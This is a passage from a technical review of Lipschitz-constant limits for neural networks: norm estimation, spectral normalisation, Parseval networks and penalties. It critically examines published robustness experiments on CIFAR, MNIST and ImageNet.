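Finding the exact maximum of such a polynomial is NP-hard in general, but the polynomials for small kernels are simple enough for a grid search. The PolyGrid algorithm evaluates $|f|$ at $S$ equally spaced values of each frequency and keeps the largest. With $S=10$ this takes 100 evaluations. The grid includes zero frequency, so PolyGrid returns exactly 1 for the averaging filter.

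Other filters peak between grid points. A filter that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour and halves the result has $|f|=|\sin\omega_2|$, with a maximum of 1 at 90 degrees. The nearest grid points are at 72 and 108 degrees, so PolyGrid returns 0.951. Dividing the grid value by $1-2d/S$, where $d$ is half the kernel's width, rounded down, restores the guarantee. For a 3 by 3 kernel and $S=10$, this multiplies the result by 1.25, giving a valid but loose bound of 1.19.

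Araujo and colleagues compared four methods on 20 kernels from a trained network. The table shows the average ratio of each estimate to the exact norm and the computing time in milliseconds. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and a lower one means the method underestimates the norm.

| Method | 1×3×3 kernels: ratio | 1×3×3 kernels: time | 32×3×3 kernels: ratio | 32×3×3 kernels: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
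| Sedghi, Gupta and Long | 0.431 | 1,088 | 0.666 | 1,729 |
| Singla and Feizi | 1.293 | 1.90 | 1.441 | 1.90 |
| Convolutional power iteration, 10 rounds | 0.973 | 4.30 | 0.972 | 4.93 |
| LipBound with PolyGrid | 0.992 | 0.49 | 0.984 | 0.63 |

LipBound is an upper bound in theory, but its average ratios are slightly below 1 because PolyGrid can miss the peak. With the correction factor, they would be 1.24 and 1.23, not much tighter than the ratios for Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi's method, which computes an upper bound from the rearranged kernel. A finer grid would need a smaller correction. With $S=100$ the factor is only 1.02, but this requires 10,000 evaluations.

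The sizes 1×3×3 and 32×3×3 suggest that every kernel in the comparison had a single output channel. If so, the test did not cover the case where LipBound is loosest, and the near-perfect ratios may not hold for ordinary layers with dozens or hundreds of output channels.

The result for Hanie Sedghi, Vineet Gupta and Philip Long's method is puzzling. For a kernel with one output channel, the method evaluates the same polynomial as PolyGrid, on a grid as fine as the image, so it should be about as accurate. Araujo and colleagues translated the method's code from one software library to another, and an error in the translation could explain the result.

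On whole networks, LipBound was 4 to 12 times as fast as ten rounds of power iteration. For a ResNet-18, it took 30 milliseconds instead of 148. But power iteration needs only one round per update if it starts from the vector saved at the previous update, as Farnia and colleagues do. That would remove most or all of LipBound's speed advantage.

### Rescaling, penalties and orthogonal layers

The three main ways to limit a layer's norm are to rescale its weights, add a penalty to the loss, and make the layer orthogonal.

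Rescaling keeps each layer's norm at or below $\beta$, apart from any error in the estimate. The same $\beta$ is a much weaker limit in a deep network than in a shallow one, because the layers' norms multiply. If every norm reaches 1.6, the product is about 4 for three layers and about 520,000 for 28. Rescaling also shrinks every direction by the same factor, including those the layer already stretched very little.

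A penalty lets training decide how to divide the limit among the layers. Yuichi Yoshida and Takeru Miyato proposed one in 2017 that adds up the squares of the spectral norms. Araujo and colleagues instead add up logarithms:

$$\lambda\sum_i\log\big(\text{LipBound}(\theta_i)\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the kernel of layer $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so this penalises the product bound for the convolutions directly. One layer can have a norm of 4 at no extra cost if another has a norm of 1/4.

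Reducing a layer's norm by 1% lowers the sum of logarithms by about 0.01, whatever the norm. The same reduction lowers Yoshida and Miyato's penalty, half the sum of squared norms, by about 1 for a layer with norm 10 and 0.0001 for a layer with norm 0.1, so their penalty acts almost entirely on the layers with the largest norms.

PolyGrid's correction factor does not affect training with the logarithmic penalty, because multiplying every estimate by 1.25 adds a constant to the loss and leaves its gradient unchanged. The penalty does not guarantee any particular norm, because the norms settle where the penalty balances the classification loss. Araujo and colleagues leave the last, fully connected layer out of the sum and cover it with a separate penalty on the Frobenius norms.

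All the singular values of an orthogonal layer equal 1, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. If the layer has fewer outputs than inputs, it also discards some directions. Luo and colleagues review several ways to construct such layers. *Parseval Networks* penalises the distance between $W^\top W$ and the identity matrix, which makes the layers only approximately orthogonal. In its simplest form, Björck orthogonalisation repeatedly replaces each singular value $x$ with $1.5x-0.5x^3$, which brings the values closer to 1. For example, 1.2 becomes 0.94 and then 0.99. The Cayley transform uses a formula with a matrix inverse to turn a suitable matrix into an exactly orthogonal one. Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter applied it to convolutions in 2021 by orthogonalising a small matrix at each frequency.

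Orthogonal layers work poorly with ReLUs, which discard the negative part of the signal. ReLUs can be replaced by sorting the hidden units in pairs, which only changes their order. The absolute value function, which needs a norm product of 2 in the ReLU network described earlier, then needs only 1. The first layer computes $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, sorting gives $(-|x|,|x|)/\sqrt2$, and the last layer subtracts the first number from the second and divides by $\sqrt2$. Both layers have norm 1, so sorting removes one source of slack in the product bound.

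*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) adds two methods that shrink only the singular values that are too large. Spectral capping uses a polynomial approximation to lower every value above the limit to roughly the limit. Spectral hammer lowers only the largest value, so it cannot guarantee that all values end up within the limit. The table shows what one ideal application of each method does to a layer with singular values 4, 2 and 0.5 if the limit is 1.

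| Method | Singular values afterwards |
|---|---|
| Rescaling | 1, 0.5, 0.125 |
| Orthogonalisation | 1, 1, 1 |
| Spectral capping | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Spectral hammer | 1, 2, 0.5 |

Capping changes the layer least among the methods that enforce the limit, but it is less clear whether this matters in practice. When Newhouse and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the networks with rescaling and those with capping both came within one percentage point of the accuracy of a baseline with ordinary weight decay, and had lower Lipschitz bounds.

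### Batch normalisation, skip connections and attention

Batch normalisation can cancel a limit on the layer before it. For each channel, it subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and multiplies by a learned factor $g$. At test time the mean and standard deviation are fixed, so the operation is linear apart from a constant shift. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest value of

$$\frac{|g|}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau}}$$

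over the channels, where $s$ is the channel's standard deviation and $\tau$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A channel with $s=0.1$ and $g=1$ is stretched tenfold.

Suppose a convolution has norm 8 and rescaling reduces it to 1. Its outputs and their standard deviations shrink to an eighth. Batch normalisation then divides by these smaller standard deviations, so the network computes almost the same function as before, even though the convolution's norm is now within its limit. A limit has an effect only if it covers the convolution and the normalisation together. Araujo and colleagues include the constant for batch normalisation in their penalty, and Farnia and colleagues left batch normalisation out of their main experiments.

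Skip connections make the bound grow with depth even when every layer respects a limit of 1. A residual block $x+g(x)$ can then have a constant of 2, so twelve of them give a bound of $2^{12}=4{,}096$. Luo and colleagues describe a remedy that multiplies $g(x)$ by a small learned weight. If that weight stays at 0.1, the bound for twelve blocks is only 3.1. Newhouse and colleagues use a weighted average instead. In a network with $N$ layers it is

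$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,g(x),$$

which keeps the constant at or below 1 as long as $g$ does the same.

The Lipschitz constant of an attention layer is harder to limit. Attention compares every pair of tokens, the pieces into which a transformer divides its input, and uses the results to set how much each token contributes to the output. Standard attention compares tokens by multiplying two linear functions of them. Doubling the input therefore quadruples the comparison scores, and the output can change more and more steeply as the input grows. Limiting the weight matrices alone cannot prevent this unless the weights are zero.

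There are two ways to keep attention's Lipschitz constant finite. The first is to compare tokens by distance instead of multiplying them, as Hyunjik Kim and colleagues did in 2021. According to Luo and colleagues, the constant is then finite for any given number of tokens $n$, but its bound still grows in proportion to $\sqrt n\log n$. The second is to keep the inputs small. Newhouse and colleagues divide the comparison scores by the dimension $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt d$, which gives attention a constant of 1 if no token has a root-mean-square size above 1.

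Layer normalisation, which most transformers use to control the size of their tokens, does not bound the Lipschitz constant. It divides each token by that token's standard deviation, so its slope grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero. LipsFormer, a 2023 design, replaces it with an operation that essentially only subtracts the mean. But LipsFormer does not limit the weights during training, so the bound on its Lipschitz constant can grow without limit.

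### Transformers with enforced limits

Newhouse and colleagues enforced a limit throughout training by constraining the weights after every update. Their results depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The usual choice, AdamW, doesn't control the spectral norm of an update. A newer one, Muon, keeps it at or below the learning rate $\eta$. With Muon, even ordinary weight decay imposes a strict limit. If each step shrinks a layer's norm $w$ by the factor $1-\lambda\eta$ and then adds at most $\eta$, the norm stops growing when

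$$w=(1-\lambda\eta)\,w+\eta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac1\lambda.$$

A decay strength of 0.1 therefore caps the norm at 10. In sweeps over 1,600 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's text, Muon reached lower loss with lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. One fully connected network had a bound of 15.2, compared with 7,619 for an AdamW network of equal accuracy. The network with the lower bound was harder to attack, but the two were also trained with different optimisers.

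On Shakespeare's text, a transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may have been poorly tuned. These bounds measure the size of the largest token, so they are not directly comparable with Euclidean ones. The limit hurt performance much more on internet text, where a transformer with 145 million weights and a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match that baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to raise the limit on each weight matrix from 1 to 16, which raised the bound on the whole network to $10^{264}$, and train on four times as much text.

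A bound of that size guarantees nothing, but the limits on the individual layers still affected training. Without any limits, the same architecture failed to train once layer normalisation was removed. The largest activation across 393,000 tokens was 160 with the limits and 148,480 in the baseline.

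## Tests of spectral normalisation on small networks

In *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, Farnia, Zhang and Tse tested spectral normalisation on 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method. Test accuracy rose in 31 of them and stayed the same, to the nearest percentage point, in the other 11. The gains under attack on CIFAR-10 were large, but the networks without normalisation had no other protection against overfitting.

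### Networks, attacks and the choice of limit

Six of the networks classified CIFAR-10 images: two versions of AlexNet, an Inception network, a ResNet, and two fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers of 512 units. The AlexNet and Inception designs came from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), which shrank both to suit small images. This AlexNet has five layers, two convolutional and three fully connected, instead of the original eight. Its second version replaces ReLU with ELU, a smoother activation. Three more networks classified MNIST digits, and AlexNet also classified SVHN house numbers.

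Besides ordinary training, Farnia and colleagues used three kinds of adversarial training. The fast gradient method (FGM) takes one step along the loss gradient. The projected gradient method (PGM) is the PGD attack, here with 15 steps. Wasserstein risk minimisation (WRM) has no fixed limit on the perturbation and charges for its size instead, by maximising

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

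They measured the accuracy of each adversarially trained network under the same kind of attack as in its training.

For each combination, they tried four to six values of the limit $\beta$ and kept the one with the highest accuracy on 500 validation images. An accuracy of 60% measured on 500 images has a standard error of about 2 points, so this procedure could easily miss the best $\beta$. That would only reduce the gains, because the final accuracies come from separate test images. However, the candidates included having no limit, which was chosen in three of the ordinary training runs. Because the method could fall back on the baseline, it would seldom do worse, so it means little that accuracy never fell.

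The Euclidean limit on the perturbation was 5% of the average image length, or about 2.44 on CIFAR-10. This is much larger than the usual limit of 0.5, probably because the pixels were scaled differently. A limit of 2.44 implies an average image length of 48.8, but the length would be below 30 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The 2016 paper crops each image to 28 by 28 pixels and rescales its 2,352 values to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives a length of $\sqrt{2352}=48.5$. A typical CIFAR-10 image has a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, so 2.44 corresponds to about 0.5 or 0.6 on that scale.

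The conference version gives the per-pixel limit as 0.1. If this is also in rescaled units, it corresponds to about 5/255 or 6/255, which is below the usual 8/255. On the 0 to 1 scale, it would be more than 25/255. The small AlexNet's 54% robust accuracy would then be implausible, since the residual networks of Wei and colleagues reached only 31.3% at 16/255.

### Accuracy with and without the limit

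The table covers the 38 combinations with ordinary training or a Euclidean attack. Each cell gives training and test accuracy in per cent, first without spectral normalisation and then with it.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | FGM | PGM | WRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 100 / 79 → 100 / 79 | 98 / 54 → 93 / 63 | 99 / 50 → 92 / 62 | 100 / 61 → 76 / 65 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet with ELU | 100 / 79 → 100 / 79 | 97 / 52 → 68 / 60 | 98 / 53 → 88 / 61 | 100 / 60 → 100 / 60 |
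| CIFAR-10, Inception | 100 / 85 → 100 / 86 | not run | 99 / 53 → 100 / 58 | 100 / 66 → 100 / 67 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 100 / 80 → 100 / 83 | not run | 99 / 49 → 100 / 55 | 100 / 63 → 100 / 66 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 98 / 49 → 68 / 53 | 60 / 36 → 60 / 46 | 57 / 36 → 55 / 46 | 60 / 41 → 62 / 50 |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 99 / 51 → 79 / 56 | 57 / 36 → 66 / 49 | 93 / 35 → 66 / 48 | 87 / 35 → 73 / 52 |
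| SVHN, AlexNet | 100 / 93 → 100 / 93 | 97 / 76 → 95 / 83 | 100 / 78 → 85 / 81 | 100 / 83 → 87 / 84 |
| MNIST, ELU network | 100 / 99 → 100 / 99 | 98 / 97 → 100 / 97 | 99 / 97 → 100 / 97 | 95 / 92 → 95 / 93 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 100 / 98 → 100 / 98 | 88 / 88 → 100 / 96 | 100 / 96 → 100 / 96 | 92 / 88 → 92 / 88 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 100 / 98 → 100 / 98 | 97 / 91 → 100 / 96 | 100 / 96 → 100 / 97 | 97 / 88 → 98 / 90 |

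The other four combinations used a per-pixel limit on CIFAR-10, and test accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points in all of them.

Normalisation improved test accuracy in 19 of the 22 runs with FGM or PGM, but in only 4 of the 10 ordinary runs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 5 to 13 points in all 14 runs with these two attacks. Sampling error on 10,000 test images is about half a point, far too small to explain such gains. Differences between repeated runs could be larger, but the paper gives only one figure per combination.

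Seven of the eleven ties were on MNIST. In six of these, test accuracy was already at least 96%, which left little room for improvement. In the seventh, the network with one hidden layer under WRM, accuracy stayed at 88%.

The WRM results are harder to interpret, because a Lipschitz limit weakens the attack itself. At the worst perturbation, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the charge, so

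$$\|\delta\|_2=\frac{\|\nabla_x\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\|_2}{\lambda}.$$

A network with half the slope is therefore tested with a perturbation half as long. The largest gain in the table, 17 points for the network with two hidden layers, may be partly due to these shorter perturbations. FGM and PGM don't have this problem, because they rescale the gradient to a fixed length.

### Lower training accuracy or higher test accuracy

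The next table shows how much of the reduction in the gap came from lower training accuracy and how much from higher test accuracy for seven runs on CIFAR-10, including the four with a per-pixel limit. The last two columns add up to the total reduction, and a negative number means that training accuracy rose.

| Network and attack | Without limit: training / test | With limit: training / test | Reduction in gap | From lower training accuracy | From higher test accuracy |
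|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, PGM, Euclidean | 99 / 50 | 92 / 62 | 19 | 7 | 12 |
| AlexNet, PGM, per-pixel | 99 / 44 | 86 / 54 | 23 | 13 | 10 |
| AlexNet, FGM, per-pixel | 100 / 51 | 67 / 56 | 38 | 33 | 5 |
| Inception, PGM, Euclidean | 99 / 53 | 100 / 58 | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| Inception, PGM, per-pixel | 98 / 48 | 62 / 56 | 44 | 36 | 8 |
| ResNet, PGM, Euclidean | 99 / 49 | 100 / 55 | 5 | −1 | 6 |
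| ResNet, PGM, per-pixel | 98 / 44 | 72 / 53 | 35 | 26 | 9 |

When the attack was limited per pixel, most of the reduction in the gap between training and test accuracy came from a worse fit to the training images. The Inception network's gap fell from 50 points to 6, but only 8 of those 44 points came from better robustness on new images. By contrast, AlexNet's gap under the Euclidean PGM attack shrank by only 19 points, but 12 of those came from higher test accuracy.

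The Euclidean results for ResNet and Inception are the most informative, because test accuracy rose by 5 or 6 points while both networks still classified essentially every perturbed training image correctly. Spectral normalisation must therefore have changed how the networks behave between the training images. Gaps of 42 and 45 points between training and test accuracy remained.

On MNIST, spectral normalisation made one network more robust but widened the gap between its training and test accuracy. The network had one hidden layer and was trained with FGM. Its training accuracy rose from 88% to 100% and its test accuracy from 88% to 96%. Without normalisation the network had failed to fit its training set, so normalisation helped optimisation rather than generalisation.

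Farnia and colleagues compared networks at the end of training, two years before Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting. Early stopping might therefore have achieved some of the gain without normalisation. When Rice and colleagues tested early stopping on CIFAR-10, it added 8.2 points with a per-pixel limit, about as much as the 5 to 10 points that normalisation added for Farnia and colleagues. With a Euclidean limit, early stopping added only 2.7 points, less than the 5 to 12 points that normalisation added on the convolutional networks. The networks in the two studies differed too much for a precise comparison, but early stopping is more likely to explain the per-pixel gains than the Euclidean ones.

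### Random labels

Farnia and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 images with random labels to see whether spectral normalisation prevents memorisation. Adversarial training alone delayed fitting only slightly. Adding spectral normalisation made the random labels hard to fit, while test accuracy on true labels stayed the same or improved.

Spectral normalisation also gave true and random labels different distributions of margins, even before any correction for the size of the weights. After ordinary training without it, the two distributions looked much the same.

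This is weaker evidence than it seems, because AlexNet is unusually easy to keep from memorising. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, the same small AlexNet failed to converge on random labels when trained with ordinary weight decay, but the small Inception network trained the same way still fitted all of them. A test on Inception would have been more informative. At the selected $\beta$, the normalised Inception network fitted 100% of its correctly labelled training images under the Euclidean attack, so its limit may have been too loose to prevent memorisation.

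### Comparison with weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation

A separate comparison used AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the Euclidean PGM attack. It included dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, and the shortcut that normalises the kernel instead of the whole convolution.

| Regularisation | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.48 |
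| Dropout | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Batch normalisation | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Weight decay | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Kernel shortcut, $\beta=1.6$ | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Spectral normalisation, $\beta=1.6$ | 0.92 | 0.60 |

Every method improved on the unregularised network. Weight decay alone added 7 points, so more than half of the 12-point gain did not require a Lipschitz limit. Spectral normalisation added 5 more and reduced training accuracy less, which suggests that it restricts the network in a more useful way.

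The comparison was uneven, though, because Farnia and colleagues selected $\beta$ from several values but reported only one setting for weight decay and one for dropout. If the accuracies come from the same 500 validation images, sampling error could also account for part of the 5-point lead. They didn't report results for spectral normalisation combined with any of the other methods, so it is unclear whether it helps a network that already has weight decay.

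The kernel shortcut comes close to testing the effect of the limit's strength. It let the norms of the two convolutions grow to more than 7, and validation accuracy was between the results for no limit and for a working limit of 1.6. This is what one would expect if smaller norms improve robustness. But the plotted run with the shortcut lasted only about 14,000 updates, compared with more than 75,000 for the working limit, so the strength of the limit was not the only difference.

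Normalisation added proportionally more time on smaller networks than on AlexNet. On MNIST, it increased ordinary training time for the network with two hidden layers from 17 to 31 seconds, or by 84%. With the 15-step PGM attack, the increase was at most 32%. Normalising the whole convolution took at most 11% longer than using the kernel shortcut.

### How far the design supports the remedy

The main runs left out weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation because the theory did not require them. This isolates the effect of the limit but also makes the baseline easy to beat. After ordinary training, the unnormalised ResNet classified only 80% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, whereas the ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained for PRBench reached 94.9%. The limit may help a well-trained network much less than it helps this poorly regularised one.

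The attacks were also weak by later standards. Farnia and colleagues left two stronger attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, to future work, and AutoAttack did not exist yet. Stronger attacks would lower accuracy with and without normalisation, but not necessarily by the same amount. Li and Spratling found that more curved loss surfaces weaken attacks. If the unnormalised networks had more curved loss surfaces than the normalised ones, PGM overstated their robustness more, and the true gain from normalisation is larger than the measured gain.

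The FGM results are less reliable because single-step training is prone to catastrophic overfitting. They include no multi-step attacks on the FGM-trained networks, so the gains of up to 13 points may not reflect real robustness.

### Parseval networks with adversarial training

An earlier experiment had a stronger baseline. In *Parseval Networks*, Moustapha Cisse and colleagues trained 28-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the same depth and width as the standard network of Rice and colleagues. The unconstrained baseline networks had weight decay, batch normalisation and dropout.

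To keep its layers approximately orthogonal, a Parseval network applies a small correction with strength $r$ after every gradient update:

$$W\leftarrow(1+r)W-r\,WW^\top W.$$

With $r=0.5$, this would be the simplest Björck step. Cisse and colleagues used $r=0.0003$ on CIFAR. At that value, one correction lowers a singular value of 1.2 by only 0.00016, but a run of 200 epochs includes about 78,000 corrections. They also rescaled the convolutions to allow for overlapping patches. The full version of their method replaces the sum in each residual block with a weighted average.

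For adversarial training, they replaced half of the images in each batch with versions perturbed by a single-step attack. They also tested with a single-step attack, whose strength they expressed relative to the length of the image. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the adversarially trained networks. "Orthogonality only" means that the residual blocks still add their input and output.

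| Dataset and network | Unaltered | 0.3% of image length | 0.6% | 1% | 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unconstrained | 95.49 | 91.17 | 88.90 | 86.75 | 84.87 |
| CIFAR-10, orthogonality only | 95.59 | 92.31 | 90.00 | 87.02 | 85.23 |
| CIFAR-10, full Parseval | 96.08 | 92.51 | 90.05 | 86.89 | 84.53 |
| CIFAR-100, unconstrained | 79.23 | 67.06 | 62.53 | 56.71 | 51.78 |
| CIFAR-100, orthogonality only | 80.34 | 69.27 | 62.93 | 53.21 | 52.60 |
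| CIFAR-100, full Parseval | 80.19 | 73.41 | 67.16 | 58.86 | 39.56 |

On CIFAR-10, the constraint changed accuracy under attack by less than 1.5 points, and the full version was slightly worse than the unconstrained network against the strongest attack. On CIFAR-100, the full version gained 6.4 points against the weakest attack but lost 12.2 points against the strongest. Its accuracy there, 39.56%, was below the 41.19% it reached without adversarial training.

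The constraint helped more without adversarial training. At a perturbation of 1%, the full version raised accuracy from 76.62% to 81.76% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.62% to 55.41% on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training and the Lipschitz limit therefore seem to provide some of the same protection, at least against a single-step attack. Combining the two worked better in smaller, fully connected networks on MNIST, where it was the most robust method.

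Cisse and colleagues concluded that combining the two methods works well against strong perturbations and that this held across datasets. The CIFAR-10 results support the conclusion when the baseline is a Parseval network without adversarial training, since accuracy against the strongest attack rose from 69.10% to 84.53%. The CIFAR-100 results for the full version contradict the conclusion. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes Parseval networks as more robust than their unconstrained counterparts without mentioning this exception.

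The strongest perturbation in this test was small, equivalent to at most about 3/255 per pixel. The constraint also limits sensitivity to input changes measured by Euclidean distance, whereas the attack limited the change to each pixel value. The results don't include training accuracy under attack, so it is unclear whether the constraint narrowed the robust generalisation gap.

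## Tests of a Lipschitz penalty on large networks

Araujo and colleagues added a Lipschitz penalty to adversarial training on much larger networks than Farnia and colleagues had used. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised robust test accuracy by about 3 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by almost 6. Rice and colleagues gained about 8 points on the same architecture with early stopping alone.

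### The combined loss

Araujo and colleagues minimised the average over the training images of

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|\theta_i\|_F\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\log\big(\text{LipBound}(\theta_i)\big).$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training, the second discourages large weights in general, and the third penalises LipBound, the upper bound on each convolution's norm. The third term's coefficient, $\lambda_2$, is 0.008 for the CIFAR datasets, so halving one layer's bound lowers the loss by $0.008\ln2$, or about 0.006.

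The third term also includes the Lipschitz constant of batch normalisation, so training can't reduce the penalty by a rescaling that leaves the network's function unchanged.

Araujo and colleagues justify the sum of logarithms as the logarithm of an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. This justification holds for a plain chain of layers but not for the residual networks they trained. If the inner parts of two residual blocks each have a constant of 0.5, the two blocks together can have a constant of up to $1.5^2=2.25$, but the product of the inner constants is 0.25.

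The penalty still discourages steep layers in a residual network, but it also falls with changes that hardly matter. Lowering the Lipschitz constant of a block's inner part from 10 to 1 reduces the penalty by the same amount as lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01, but the first change reduces the block's bound from 11 to 2, and the second only from 1.1 to 1.01.

### Networks and attacks

Araujo and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and a width factor of 10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained for 200 epochs with batches of 200 images, cutting the learning rate to a tenth of its value after epochs 60, 120 and 160. The training attack used ten PGD steps with a per-pixel limit of 8/255.

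The test attack was much stronger, running PGD for 200 steps from each of ten random starts and keeping the perturbation with the highest loss. A second test used a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that limited the perturbation's Euclidean norm to 0.6 or 0.8. This attack looks for a small perturbation that makes a wrong class outscore the correct one.

Araujo and colleagues point out that the set of perturbations with Euclidean length up to 0.8 has about the same volume as the set allowed by the per-pixel limit. But a Euclidean attack can change a few pixels by far more than 8/255, and the networks never encountered changes that large in training. The Carlini–Wagner results therefore measure how well robustness carries over to an unfamiliar kind of attack, as well as to new images.

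For ImageNet, they trained a 101-layer residual network for 80 epochs, with five PGD steps per update. They also used weight decay, label smoothing and a running average of the weights, so the baseline was better protected against overfitting than the networks of Farnia and colleagues.

### Accuracy with and without the penalty

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the two CIFAR datasets. For comparison, Araujo and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty based on norms estimated by ten rounds of power iteration.

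| Dataset and training | Unaltered | PGD, 8/255 | Carlini–Wagner, 0.6 | Carlini–Wagner, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no penalty | 86.4 | 42.6 | 47.7 | 33.4 |
| CIFAR-10, power iteration | 78.8 | 43.4 | 52.1 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-10, LipBound | 80.8 | 45.7 | 54.7 | 43.8 |
| CIFAR-100, no penalty | 59.1 | 19.9 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
| CIFAR-100, LipBound | 55.2 | 21.5 | 29.4 | 22.6 |

The penalised networks classified fewer clean images correctly but kept a larger share of their correct predictions under attack. Under PGD, the unpenalised network kept 49% of its correct predictions on CIFAR-10, while the network with LipBound kept 57%. On CIFAR-100, the share rose from 34% to 39%. Because this gain only slightly outweighed the loss of clean accuracy, robust accuracy rose by just 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points on CIFAR-100.

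The gains were larger under the Euclidean attack, up to 10.4 points on CIFAR-10. One reason may be that the penalty limits each layer's norm in Euclidean distance. Another may be that the baseline had more room to improve against an attack it had not trained on.

LipBound did better than power iteration, but part of its advantage may come from acting more like a penalty on all the weights rather than from being a more accurate estimate. LipBound adds up a separate maximum for every output channel, so reducing it shrinks all the channels, whereas the true spectral norm depends only on the direction the layer stretches most.

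The size of the gains is also uncertain. Araujo and colleagues chose $\lambda_2$ from ten values without saying whether they used separate validation images. If they used the test images, the penalised results are slightly too high. They don't give $\lambda_1$ or say whether the unpenalised network had the same general penalty on its weights, so some of the gain might not come from the Lipschitz term.

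They report a spread for each CIFAR figure but not how many runs it covers. For the unpenalised networks, the spread rounds to zero under every attack, which would be surprising if they had trained several networks independently. With LipBound on CIFAR-10, the spread is 0.2 points under PGD and about 2 points in the other three columns. The gains of 3.1 points under PGD and 10.4 points under the stronger Euclidean attack are well outside these spreads.

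The penalty had much smaller effects on ImageNet, as the next table shows. The PGD limits of 0.02 and 0.031 correspond to about 5/255 and 8/255.

| $\lambda_2$ | Unaltered | PGD, 0.02 | PGD, 0.031 | Carlini–Wagner, 1 | Carlini–Wagner, 2 | Carlini–Wagner, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.9 | 25.1 | 11.8 | 30.7 | 16.8 | 9.9 |
| 0.0006 | 51.5 | 25.5 | 12.1 | 31.6 | 17.7 | 10.5 |
| 0.0010 | 51.9 | 25.9 | 12.3 | 33.8 | 20.4 | 12.9 |

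Every figure improves as the penalty gets stronger, including accuracy on unaltered images. This consistency is encouraging, but the gain under PGD at the training limit is only half a point, and each row comes from a single reported result. The gains may be small because the penalty was eight to thirteen times weaker than on CIFAR, or because the baseline was better regularised. A stronger penalty might have helped more, or it might have lowered accuracy on unaltered images, as it did on CIFAR.

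### Whether generalisation improved

Araujo and colleagues conclude from the ImageNet results that the penalised networks generalise better. Test accuracy was higher, but they report no training accuracies to compare it with. The gap between training and test accuracy may have widened, if the penalty improved the fit to the training set, or narrowed mainly because the fit got worse.

On CIFAR-10, ordinary test accuracy fell by almost 6 points, which suggests that the penalty made the training images harder to fit. The robust generalisation gap therefore probably narrowed, but its size is unknown because the training accuracies are missing. Those accuracies matter mainly for testing the theory's prediction that a Lipschitz limit narrows the gap.

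### Slopes around the test images

Araujo and colleagues measured the norm of the network's Jacobian at each CIFAR-10 test image to see whether penalising layers separately affects the whole network. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the class scores with respect to the pixel values, so its norm at an image is the steepest slope of the scores there.

After ordinary training, the penalty made the norms more concentrated. Araujo (2021) reports in *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* that the median norm rose while fewer images had very high norms. In this case, the penalty mainly removed extreme slopes. The distribution shifted more when Araujo and colleagues combined the penalty with adversarial training.

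These histograms show that the penalty changed the function the network computes, not just its weights. They are weaker evidence about robustness because they don't account for the margins.

### Comparison with an early-stopped network

Araujo and colleagues do not mention early stopping, and they trained for long enough that robust overfitting was likely. Rice and colleagues had trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 without a Lipschitz penalty and recorded its best and final robust accuracy.

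| Network | Unaltered | Robust accuracy | Test attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues, best checkpoint | 86.1 | 56.8 | 10 PGD steps |
| Rice and colleagues, end of training | 86.6 | 48.6 | 10 PGD steps |
| Araujo and colleagues, no penalty | 86.4 | 42.6 | 200 PGD steps, 10 starts |
| Araujo and colleagues, LipBound | 80.8 | 45.7 | 200 PGD steps, 10 starts |

The early-stopped network is 11.1 points more robust than the penalised one and 5.3 points more accurate on unaltered images. But it was tested against a weaker attack, which exaggerates its advantage in robustness.

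Comparing the two networks trained without early stopping or a Lipschitz penalty gives a rough idea of how much this matters. They have almost the same accuracy on unaltered images, but their robust accuracies differ by 6.0 points, which reflects both the stronger attack and the other training settings. Subtracting 6.0 points from the early-stopped network's robust accuracy would still leave 50.8%, about 5 points more than the penalised network's.

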